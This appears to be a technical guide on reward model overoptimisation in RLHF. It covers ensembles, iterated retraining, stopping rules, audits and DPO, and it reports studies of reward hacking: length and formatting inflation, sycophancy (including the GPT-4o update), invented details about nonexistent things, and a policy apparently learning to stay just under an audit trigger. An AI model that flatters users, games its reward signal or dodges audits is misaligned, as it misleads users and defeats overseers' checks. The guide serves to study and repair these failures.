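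They tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts that users had typed on Arena, drew 600 answers to each from a 4-billion-parameter model, and grouped these into 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then measured the gold score of best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score. Log M fitted about as well, at 99.0%, while √M and M fitted much worse, at 80.3% and 57.1%. For the larger proxies, trained on clean labels, √log M fitted better than all three alternatives.

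The rule still held when simulated noise flipped about a third of the labels, though the fit was a little looser. It also held for an idealised version of reinforcement learning, in which the researchers reweighted existing answers by their scores instead of training a policy. The good fit from 600 comparisons upwards makes a threshold at 2,000 unlikely, which suggests that newer base models learn from fewer comparisons.

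Aouad and colleagues advise developers to let K grow in step with log M. For best-of-n, where the divergence is close to log n − 1, n can therefore grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. Developers can't calculate a specific value of K from this advice, because nobody knows p for a real set of prompts. The advice is also less well tested than the rule itself, since the fits concern the height of the peak, not its position. In these experiments, more comparisons always meant more prompts, so a team that collects more ratings on the same prompts may see a different result. Nobody has tested the rule with human raters or an actual training run.

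### Collecting new comparisons between rounds

When the policy has moved too far from the reward model's training data, developers can stop, collect comparisons of its latest answers and refit the reward model. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve implies for this. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k and the constants stay the same, the total gain is

k × (d/k) × [ α − β log(d/k) ] = d(α − β log d + β log k)

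In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.4, splitting the distance of 4.48 into four rounds would raise the gain from 1.79 to 4.28, assuming each round starts from the previous round's policy.

That assumption caused problems in practice. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of RLHF with a policy of 410 million parameters, small reward models and a gold model of 7 billion. In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, the gold model chose between them, and the researchers fitted a new reward model and ran PPO. When they continued from the latest policy, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. When they restarted from the supervised model each time and treated the data the same way, results improved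 every round. Continued training had probably made the policy's answers too uniform for it to recover, even with a better reward model.

As a compromise, Wolf and colleagues started each round from a blend of the previous round's starting and final parameters. Results improved steadily but remained worse than with restarting, and the method couldn't fix the runs that had gone most wrong.

They also found that training each reward model on all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the newest ones or a mixed sample of constant size, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. Beyond about 200 nats, the first round's policy had negative gold scores, while every method that restarted from the supervised model still had positive scores in the fourth round.

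Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. It is hard to judge from these results how much a real team would gain, because the simulation began with only 1,000 comparisons. The later rounds may have helped partly by bringing the data up to a reasonable amount. A team that starts with 50,000 comparisons would gain less from the extra data, but it still needs ratings of the kind of text its policy now writes.

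### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

Another option is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Suppose three reward models score the café answers B and C as follows:

| | B: short and to the point | C: long and flattering |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Reward model 2 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Reward model 3 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Mean | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Lowest score | 0.9 | 0.0 |
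| Mean minus half the variance | 1.0 | 0.75 |

C still has the highest mean score because one reward model scores it far too high. B comes out ahead if we use each answer's lowest score instead, or subtract a penalty for disagreement between the reward models. Both methods are forms of pessimism because they score an answer below its mean when the reward models disagree about it.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested all three methods with five reward models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. In some runs they also reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, neither pessimistic method overoptimised, while the mean did when the labels were noisy. Ensembles raised the final gold score over the average result for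 a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

With PPO, pessimism across an ensemble of reward models reduced overoptimisation but didn't remove it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 removed it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to avoid a decline in gold score, and its final gold score was then clearly lower. Four or five reward models were enough for the ensemble, and its gains added to those from larger reward models and more data.

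Running five reward models during training takes a lot of memory. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a design that uses less memory, in which one language model has three scoring layers. In PPO, this design reached about the same gold scores as three separate reward models.

Ensembles can't detect an error that all their reward models share. If the raters liked flattery, every reward model trained on their choices will score C above B, and there will be no disagreement to penalise. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging more reward models brings the policy's true reward closer to the ideal, and that the error halves each time the number of models quadruples. But the proof assumes that the reward models' errors average out to zero, and the effect of shared errors remains an open question. They also cite a comparison by Eisenstein and colleagues,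 which found some ensemble methods more effective than others but, according to its title, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

The advantage was smaller in repeated training. Wolf and colleagues combined the reward models from successive rounds and found that averaging them was no better overall than using the latest one. With larger reward models, taking either the mean or the lowest score gave results that by the fourth round were close to those from pooling all the comparisons.

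Pessimism needs some estimate of how uncertain a score is, but that estimate doesn't have to come from an ensemble. Aouad and colleagues list work by Huang and colleagues (2025) on best-of-n among the pessimistic methods that can reduce overoptimisation. They also describe a 2023 proof by Zhu and colleagues that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward model can fail where one trained on a pessimistic version succeeds, as long as the comparisons cover the right kinds of answers.

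### When to stop

For reinforcement learning, the most dependable approach is to save versions of the policy during training and have raters compare each one with the supervised model. Because the gold score depends on the square root of the divergence, it makes sense to space the versions evenly on that scale, for example at 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 nats. With 780 independent judgements per version, the margin of error is about 3.5 points, and five versions would cost roughly $2,600 at $0.67 a judgement. If several versions are within the margin of the best one, the one with the smallest divergence is the safest choice, because the gold score changes little near its peak and that policy has drifted least. The chosen version then needs a new set of judgements, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be an overestimate.

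Fitting one of the formulas to the early versions can show roughly where the peak will be, but small measurement errors can shift the estimate considerably. In the best-of-n example, exact gains of 0.75 at 1 nat and 0.914 at 2 nats give the correct peak of 4 nats. If the second gain were measured as 0.88 instead, the estimated peak would be 3 nats. The estimate is accurate enough to help choose which versions to show to raters, but deciding when to stop still requires their ratings.

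Best-of-n is easier to tune because a team can use one batch of answers to estimate quality at every smaller n. Suppose the reward model has scored 16 answers to each prompt and people have rated them. In a random set of four, the highest-scoring answer is selected whenever it is included, which happens 25% of the time, and the second-highest is selected 20% of the time. Weighting the human ratings by these probabilities gives the expected quality for n = 4, and the team can reweight the same ratings for any other n up to 16. Gao et al. and Coste et al. both drew their best-of-n curves this way.

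The same rated answers can also give a forecast for reinforcement learning before any training. Following Monteiro Paes and colleagues, a team can estimate the quality of the best policy for a given penalty as

predicted quality = Σ [ quality × exp(score / penalty) ] / Σ exp(score / penalty)

where both sums run over answers drawn from the supervised model. For the café prompt with a penalty of 1, this gives 0.56, as it should. The forecast settled down with fewer than 1,000 answers per prompt in most of their tests, but it needs many more when the penalty is small. At InstructGPT's penalty of 0.02, one lucky answer would receive nearly all the weight. The method is therefore useful for ruling out settings that already do harm under a strong penalty, and much less so for finding the best weak one.

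Between human checks, a team can use disagreement among reward models as a warning sign. In Coste and colleagues' experiments with noisy labels, the variance between reward models grew about 2.5-fold when PPO maximised their mean, but by only 20% when PPO was penalised for disagreement between them. Nobody has established a threshold, but a team could reasonably pause and call in raters when the variance has doubled. A steady variance is less informative, since reward models with the same bias agree.

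Once raters stop preferring the newer versions, more training on the same reward model is unlikely to help. The simulations by Wolf and colleagues suggest refitting the reward model at that point on all the old comparisons plus new ones of the latest policy's answers, then restarting from the supervised model.

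## Finding and repairing reward hacking

In *reward hacking*, answers score highly through features that the reward model overvalues, such as length or flattery. New comparisons from raters can repair the reward model only if the raters judge those features correctly. Developers therefore first need to know whether the model is mispredicting raters' preferences or accurately predicting preferences that serve users badly.

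In the café example, the flattering answer C leads the blunt answer B by one point, so the reward model predicts that 73% of raters would choose C. A developer could gather 50 pairs in which a flattering answer has a similar lead and show them to new raters. If the raters choose the flattering answer only 40% of the time, the reward model has learned the wrong pattern. If they choose it about 73% of the time, the reward model predicts raters accurately and any fault is in the ratings. Finding that fault requires people who know about cafés and have time to check the rent.

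### Length and formatting

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes this kind of hacking to compression. A single score has to represent truthfulness, tone, safety and much else, so simple features that often accompanied good ratings can dominate it. Length is the classic example, and Stiennon and colleagues had already used test pairs to expose a bias towards it in 2020.

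Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much such features contribute. They trained policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters for 600 steps of RLOO, with a KL penalty of 0.005. The average of two larger reward models served as the gold score. The two reward models used in training, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, each agreed with the gold score on 79.8% of held-out pairs. The researchers borrowed the term *rent* from economics for the part of the training score that the gold score doesn't support:

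rent = training score − gold score

with both scores in standard deviations. If training raises the first score by 1 and the gold score by 0.59, then 41% of the gain is rent. By the end of training, the share was between 41% and 66%, depending on the combination of policy and reward model. The gold score levelled off but hardly fell, which the researchers attribute to the KL penalty.

Answers grew most when the Qwen policy trained on the Llama-based reward model, from 218 tokens to 847. The researchers estimated the contribution of length by comparing answers that separate training runs gave to the same prompt. Length accounted for 14% to 30% of the added rent, though the estimate is correlational and overlaps with formatting. The shorter answer won 55.6% of the pairs in the training labels, so the reward for length looks like misprediction. Not all the extra words were padding, since the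 gold score rose slightly with length for the Qwen policies, though it fell for the Llama policies.

A program can test formatting more directly by deleting it and rescoring the otherwise unchanged answer. When both the policy and the reward model came from Qwen, formatting accounted for 35% of the added rent. Under the Llama-based reward model, formatting accounted for at most 4%, and lists of outside resources for about 5%. The two reward models therefore had quite different weak spots, despite having the same accuracy. Best-of-n showed no rent from formatting, so the policy must have learned to exploit formatting during reinforcement learning.

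A developer who tests formatting by deleting one feature at a time can wrongly conclude that it hardly matters. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, a follow-up by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), examined policies whose typical answer had more than 16 headings and bold phrases and about as many list markers. Deleting the headings and bold type lowered the training score by 0.17 standard deviations, and deleting the list markers lowered it by 0.03. Deleting both lowered it by 0.49, more than twice the sum. The same test works for emojis or anything else that a program can remove cleanly.

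Larger public models show a similar pattern. Wang, Du and colleagues looked at three open model series with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Tülu 3. In each, formatting became 15 to 24 percentage points more common during preference training, then stayed level while the models trained on checkable answers.

### Sycophancy

*Sycophancy* means seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a mistaken belief. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. These models are long out of date, but the paper's analysis of where the behaviour came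 from is still useful.

The researchers took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public helpfulness data and had GPT-4 describe each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A simple statistical model using these features correctly predicted the human choice for 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also favoured truthful answers.

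No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points, but a weak KL penalty magnifies even small preferences. With Stiennon and colleagues' penalty of 0.05, the best policy would multiply an answer's odds by about 120 if 56% of raters preferred it.

As Anthropic trained Claude 2 by reinforcement learning, the model increasingly tailored its feedback to what users said they liked and more often repeated their mistakes about who wrote a poem. But using the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers made those repeated mistakes less common. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning must have contributed too.

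The experiments by Wang, Du and colleagues suggest one reason for such mixed results. They reused 300 of Sharma and colleagues' factual questions, some with a wrong answer suggested by the user. Within each policy, answers that followed the suggestion got about the same training score as answers that didn't, while their gold score was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. The reward models missed the fault but didn't reward it, and sycophancy stayed close to its starting level. Made-up details were different. The researchers also asked about some 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist:

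| Policy | Reward model | Ordinary factual questions left unanswered | Questions about nonexistent things answered with invented details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (supervised model) | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen-based | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama-based | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None (supervised model) | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen-based | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama-based | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen-based reward model scored confident, specific answers higher than honest admissions of uncertainty, so policies trained with it invented details. The Llama-based one gave high scores to answers that appeared diligent, so its policies explained how to look things up instead of answering. Switching from the first reward model to the second to stop the invented details would have produced a model that evaded most factual questions.

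### When people prefer agreement

To test whether people prefer sycophantic answers, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote two kinds of reply, one that explained the mistake and one that argued persuasively for it. Five people judged each pair without internet access. They tended to choose the truthful reply, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. On the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model scored the false reply higher 45% of the time. The raters didn't hold the misconceptions, so they had less reason to want agreement than a real user who did.

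In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied people with more at stake. They first tested 11 models on requests for personal advice and found that the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

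Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested the effect of such replies. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight exchanges with a model that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. Those with the agreeable model were 25% more convinced afterward that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Even so, across the experiments participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return to the model. A developer who trained on those quality ratings would be training the model to agree with users, no matter how accurately the reward model predicted the ratings.

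The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may reflect a dislike of criticism. Existing training data also seems to favour agreement less uniformly than these results might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three collections of human comparisons, including Arena votes, using a grader that accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common. The largest differences often appeared where agreement was appropriate, so penalising all agreement would also penalise many good answers.

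### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known case of sycophancy began with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, started to withdraw it three days later, and explained the failure in two accounts.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much weight on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gives more detail. In reinforcement learning, the company weights and combines several reward signals. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they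 weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless individually can add up to cause harm. Suppose the primary signal scores B at 1 and C at 0.5, while each new signal scores B at 0 and C at 1. With one new signal weighted at 20%, B still wins by 0.8 to 0.6. With two, the primary signal's weight falls to 60% and C wins by 0.7 to 0.6. OpenAI published no weights and called its explanation an early assessment, so the actual mechanism may have been more complicated.

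OpenAI's tests before release gave conflicting evidence. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style and didn't name sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users, and later said this was the wrong decision.

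The user trial couldn't have caught this problem because it measured users' approval, which the new signal also rewarded. The expert testers were the only check that didn't depend on users' approval or on a fixed set of test questions.

OpenAI first changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, then spent about 24 hours restoring the earlier version. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour, including hallucination and deception, block a release even when the user trial looks good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early, and revise its use of feedback to favour users' long-term satisfaction. Neither account includes figures outsiders could use to judge whether these changes work.

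### Checks during training

The easiest check is to count simple features, such as tokens, headings, list items, closing summaries and unanswered questions, at every saved version of the policy. A jump from 218 to 847 tokens deserves investigation but doesn't prove a fault. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues replaced a weak reward model with better ones, answers became longer and more heavily formatted while the gold score improved. Deleting a feature and rescoring the answers with both the training reward model and an independent one helps distinguish reward hacking from real improvement.

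It is also worth running an independent reward model on all the answers. In one of Wang, Du and colleagues' training runs, the share of the gain that the gold score didn't support was 7% at step 50 and 39% at step 600. This couldn't be seen from the training score, which rose steadily throughout. The second reward model should be trained on different ratings, since otherwise it may share the first one's faults.

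Next, someone should read the highest-scoring answers. The most useful comparisons are between pairs of answers with almost equal independent scores but very different training scores, because they isolate features that only the training reward model scores highly. Wang, Du and colleagues had a language model describe 228 such pairs. Structured formatting, bulleted key points, closing summaries, lists of resources and disclaimers appeared mainly in the answers with inflated training scores. Self-praise was rare, and no answer contained text addressed to the grader. Reading can also raise false alarms. When a program removed the closing summaries, which had looked suspicious, the gold score usually fell by more than the training score.

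The last and most expensive check is to send samples to raters who supplied no training data. They should see some prompts that contain a false belief or ask about something that doesn't exist, because ordinary prompts rarely do. They also need the correct answer or enough time to find it, since paid judges often approve wrong answers that look convincing. Without these precautions, a high approval rate could mean only that the new raters share the old raters' tastes.

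### Changing the comparisons

When a reward model mispredicts raters, the obvious repair is more data, which works well in simulation. Wang, Du and colleagues trained reward models on 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 comparisons and used each to choose the best of 64 answers. The share of the gain that was rent fell from 42% to 25% to 17%. The labels came from the gold score, so these figures exclude any errors that real raters would add.

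Balancing the data by length takes less work but may not be enough, because the labels in that experiment already slightly favored shorter answers. Several other repairs use data augmentation, adding artificial pairs that teach the reward model what to ignore. One is RRM, a 2025 method for training more robust reward models.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran a controlled test of the general idea. They added about 600 pairs for each of four features (headings, lists, summaries and resource lists) to 3,000 ordinary comparisons. The two answers in each pair were identical except that one lacked the feature. In another 600 pairs, one answer lacked a random sentence, to keep the reward for actual content stable. By changing only the labels on the added pairs, the researchers could raise or lower the reward model's score for each feature. Nearly all of the intended changes for headings and lists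 also appeared on answers from an already trained policy, but the changes for lists were less than half as large as on the supervised model's answers. A team that adds such pairs should therefore check their effect on its policy's current output.

Editing a reward model could have severe side effects. In two of the eight edited models, the researchers had lowered the score for headings and raised it for closing summaries, without directly changing the reward for length. Policies trained on these two models began to write very long answers, and 48% and 30% of their answers, respectively, reached the token limit.

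### Penalties and reward shaping

Developers can also adjust the reward model's scores without changing the model. A length penalty subtracts points for longer answers, and Wang, Du and colleagues tuned one in short trial runs to keep answers within 4% of their original length. Over the full 600 steps, answers shrank to 152 tokens. Two language-model judges preferred the resulting policy to the supervised model 60.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% for a policy trained without repair. Taking the lower of two reward models' scores also did worse, at 61.4%, and answers grew to 728 tokens. The judges may account for some of the length penalty's poor result, since language models often favour longer answers, but that bias can't explain the poor result of the second method, which produced long answers.

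*Reward shaping* passes the score through a formula before training, often to make very high scores count for less, because errors there do the most damage. For example, the sigmoid function turns the café scores of 0, 1 and 2 into 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88. B's lead over A is now larger than C's lead over B, so training at first does more to remove the general tips than to add flattery. The order is unchanged, so best-of-n would choose the same answers as before, and a policy trained for long enough with a weak KL penalty would still learn to give C.

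Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler change to reduce sycophancy. Before the reward model scored a conversation, they inserted a message in which the user asked for truthful answers. Choosing the best of many answers then produced less sycophancy than with the unmodified reward model. On the hardest misconceptions, the unmodified reward model still picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time when choosing from 4,096 answers by a model told to be sycophantic. A perfect judge would have had to do so only about 25% of the time, so a better reward model could reduce sycophancy substantially.

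### Fresh ratings and written feedback

A repair made before training can stop working as the policy changes. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) therefore repeated the repair during training. They asked an expert, played by the strong language model Claude Opus, for written criticism as well as a score, and used both to update the reward model. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories in one task, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for AI alignment research in the other.

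Training on an unrepaired reward model used fewer expert judgements than training directly on the expert's scores. It achieved 8% of the direct method's improvement on the stories and 39% on the experiment plans.

| Repair | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Update the reward model's instructions | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgements | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tune the reward model on the expert's written judgements | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

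Reward models trained only on the expert's scores, without its written criticism, succumbed to overoptimisation sooner, probably because a score doesn't show what was wrong with a story. The first update to the instructions helped, but later ones added little. In one run with updated instructions, the policy eventually started to write extremely long answers and switch languages, and its expert score collapsed. Sending the expert answers chosen by uncertainty or disagreement worked no better than sending answers chosen at random. The expert was itself a language model, and its scores were also used to measure success, so the results reveal little about any blind spots it had.

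### Frequent audits

Another way to use a small number of reliable judgements is to put them directly into the reward. In the audits that Wang, Du and colleagues tested, most answers earned the ordinary training score. With probability p, an answer instead earned

audited reward = gold score − F × (rent above a tolerance)

where F sets the size of the fine. The tolerance was the level that 90% of the supervised model's answers stayed below. The researchers varied p and F but kept their product at 1. An answer whose rent exceeded the tolerance by half a standard deviation would lose 25 points in a 2% audit and 2.5 points in a 20% audit, and the expected loss is 0.5 in both cases.

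| Audits | Share of answers audited | F | Win rate over the supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 66.6% |
| Rare and severe | 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| Frequent and mild | 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| Gold score without a fine | 5% | 0 | 68.0% |
| Targeted at suspicious answers | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% |

Making audits ten times as frequent raised the win rate by about 4 points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Rare, severe audits halved the share of the gain that was rent but barely improved the answers. One likely reason is that a few huge penalties dominated the updates and made training erratic.

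Targeted audits checked an answer when the training reward model scored it much higher than a second reward model did. They gave the best result, but per audit they were about as effective as random audits. The researchers planned to audit 5% of answers, but the share rose as the policy changed. They also found slightly more answers than expected just below the threshold that triggered an audit, which could mean that the policy was learning to avoid audits. Compared with random audits, this excess was within the margin of error, so it may be due to chance.

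Few teams could afford to have humans audit 20% of the answers. Each run produced about 307,000 answers, so at $0.67 a judgement the audit would cost roughly $41,000 per run. In practice the auditor would usually be a stronger language model, and the policy could then learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

### Forecasting the effect of a repair

Because repairs have side effects, developers would like to know them before paying for a training run. Wang, Zhang and colleagues show that a fairly simple calculation predicts many of them. A developer draws about 16 answers per prompt from the current policy, scores them with the old and new reward models, and computes

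change in a feature ≈ κ × average over prompts of Cov( feature, new score − old score )

The covariance is positive when answers with more of the feature gain more from the edit, and κ (kappa) depends on how long and how fast training runs. The feature can be length, formatting, refusals or an independent quality score. For example, if longer answers gain more from an edit that was meant to reward headings, the covariance for length is positive.

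The researchers used the covariance method to forecast the results of 54 training runs before starting them. The runs used six starting policies and the edited reward models described above. After 200 steps, the forecasts had the right direction for all 20 changes on which they agreed across the starting policies, and they explained 82% of the overall movement in headings, lists and length. A forecast based only on the reward for each listed feature explained 50%, mainly because it missed nearly all of the change in length. When the researchers replaced the reward model with better-trained ones, the covariance method explained 66% of the movement. Under a rule set in advance, the 82% figure excludes the two edited reward models that caused runaway length, even though a developer would most need a warning in those cases.

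Forecasts of rent became unreliable sooner. They ranked the edits almost perfectly after 20 to 30 steps, with a rank correlation of 0.94, but by the end of the runs the order had largely reversed (−0.77). A short trial run would have misled a developer in the same way. The order held for the better-trained reward models. The reversal seemed to come from edits that lowered the reward for headings, after which the policy moved unusually far.

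The café example shows how a forecast can reverse. Suppose a developer lowers C's score by 1.5 points. Under the supervised model, C's quality of 0.5 is above the average of 0.40, so the edit has a covariance of −0.03 with true quality and at first slows improvement slightly. Training with a KL penalty of 1 raises C's probability to 0.53 and average quality to 0.56, which leaves C below average. The same edit now has a covariance of +0.04, so it helps. Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend recalculating the forecast at later checkpoints and tracking how far the policy has drifted. They tested the method only on policies with 1.7 billion parameters.

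## Choosing between a reward model and direct preference training

Developers can avoid fitting, auditing and repairing a separate reward model by training the policy directly on the comparisons. The best-known method of *direct preference training* is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Direct preference training saves a lot of computation and in theory leads to the same policy as RLHF, but the results often differ, mainly because a limited set of comparisons determines far less than the theory assumes.

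### From the penalised optimum to DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the formula that links the score to the best policy under a KL penalty:

r(x, y) = β log [ π*(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can calculate Z(x), but it is the same for both answers in a comparison, so it cancels out of the score difference that the Bradley–Terry loss uses:

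r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log [ π*(y_w | x) / π_SFT(y_w | x) ] − β log [ π*(y_l | x) / π_SFT(y_l | x) ]

Putting this difference into the Bradley–Terry loss, with the policy under training in place of π*, gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( β log [ π(y_w | x) / π_SFT(y_w | x) ] − β log [ π(y_l | x) / π_SFT(y_l | x) ] )

A developer runs the policy and the frozen supervised model over two existing answers, then adjusts the policy to lower the loss. This requires no reward model or value function, and no sampling during training.

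The café example confirms the algebra. With β = 1, the best policy and the supervised model give these logarithms:

| Answer | Supervised model | Best policy | log (π* / π_SFT) | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: general tips | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 | 0 |
| B: short and to the point | 0.30 | 0.29 | −0.03 | 1 |
| C: long and flattering | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 2 |

Each logarithm is log Z, or 1.03, below the score, so neighbouring answers still differ by 1. β times the logarithm therefore works as an *implicit reward*, and anyone who has both models can use it to score answers. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form can express any reward function, up to a constant for each prompt, so in principle DPO loses no generality. But DPO doesn't correct the raters' mistakes. Given enough ratings of all three pairs, in which 73% of raters prefer C to B, it would arrive at the same flattering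 policy as RLHF.

Each DPO update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The update is weighted by the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the wrong choice. This weight is 0.5 for every pair at the start, when the trained model and the reference model are identical, and 0.02 once the preferred answer's implicit reward is 4 points higher than the rejected answer's. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, a simpler method without the weight could make the model degenerate.

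### What DPO still needs from supervised fine-tuning

The supervised model is the reference model in the loss, and ideally it also generated the answers that raters compared. In public comparison datasets, the answers often come from another model. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on the preferred answers first and using the resulting model as the reference.

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on general instructions, then trained it on comparisons that put safety first and helpfulness second. Separate models judged the results.

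| Training | Safe answers |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on general instructions | 41.6% |
| The same, then DPO | 55.4% |
| Further fine-tuning on safe answers from the preference data, then DPO | 71.8% |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% |
| General instructions, then a reward model and PPO | 99.5% |

The last filter for DPO removed pairs in which both answers were safe. The labels in those pairs favoured the more helpful answer, so the model learned helpfulness from them. Without them, its helpfulness score fell from 2.46 to −2.86. PPO's safety rate, 99.6% with the extra fine-tuning, barely depended on the starting model, though its answers became more helpful.

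### Why preferred answers can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on how far the preferred answer gains on the rejected one. Suppose the only comparison for the café prompt prefers B to A, and β is 1. Two very different policies then have the same loss:

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | Supervised loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.20 |
| Mostly B | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
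| Mostly C | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 2.12 |

In the last row, the preferred answer has lost more than half of its probability, and C, which no rater saw, has nearly all of the total. Xu and colleagues prove a general version of this. Every policy that PPO could reach with a reward model fitted to the data also minimises the DPO loss, but so do some policies that PPO could not reach. Their example is a policy that gives 90% of its probability to an answer the reference model never gives. Real language models give no answer a probability of exactly zero, so the difference between PPO and DPO is less absolute than the proof suggests.

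A reward model fitted to the same single comparison would also have no evidence about C and might overrate it. But a PPO policy drifting towards C would produce C during training and receive a KL penalty each time, which would be 1.46 points when C's probability was 0.86. DPO applies its reference model only to the answers in the data set.

The fall is common in practice, and some of it is harmless. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) discuss one reason in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. If developers fine-tuned the reference model on the preferred answers, those answers resemble its own output. The average of log(π/π_ref) over them is then roughly the negative of a KL divergence, so the average starts at zero and falls as soon as the policy moves away from the reference model. In their experiments, win rates first improved as this average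 fell, then worsened as it fell further.

In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and found that most tokens' log-probabilities moved by less than 2.5. But the worst-affected token in an answer typically fell by about 10, making it about 22,000 times less likely. A few such tokens can make a whole answer much less likely even when the probabilities of the other tokens hardly change. This may be why a model's writing can improve even as the preferred answers become less likely.

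### Adding a supervised loss

One possible remedy is to add a tenth of the supervised loss on B to the DPO loss. The last column of the café table shows the totals, which are 0.15 for the policy that mostly answers B and 0.31 for the one that mostly answers C, so minimizing the loss now favors the first policy.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive this combination from a pessimistic rule. For each policy, imagine the reward model that fits the comparisons reasonably well but scores that policy's answers as low as it can, relative to some baseline answers. Then choose the policy that does best against its own worst-case reward model. A policy that relies on answers outside the data does badly, because nothing in the comparisons stops the imagined reward model from marking those answers down. Under some conditions on the class of reward models,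 the rule reduces to

loss = DPO loss + ηβ × supervised loss on the baseline answers

where η (eta) sets the strength of the imitation. Raising β only changes how strongly each comparison pulls, whereas the supervised term changes the direction of the pull. Liu and colleagues also prove that the shortfall against any policy whose answers the data cover well shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons. Four times as many comparisons would halve it. They used the preferred answers as the baseline and called the method regularised preference optimisation (RPO).

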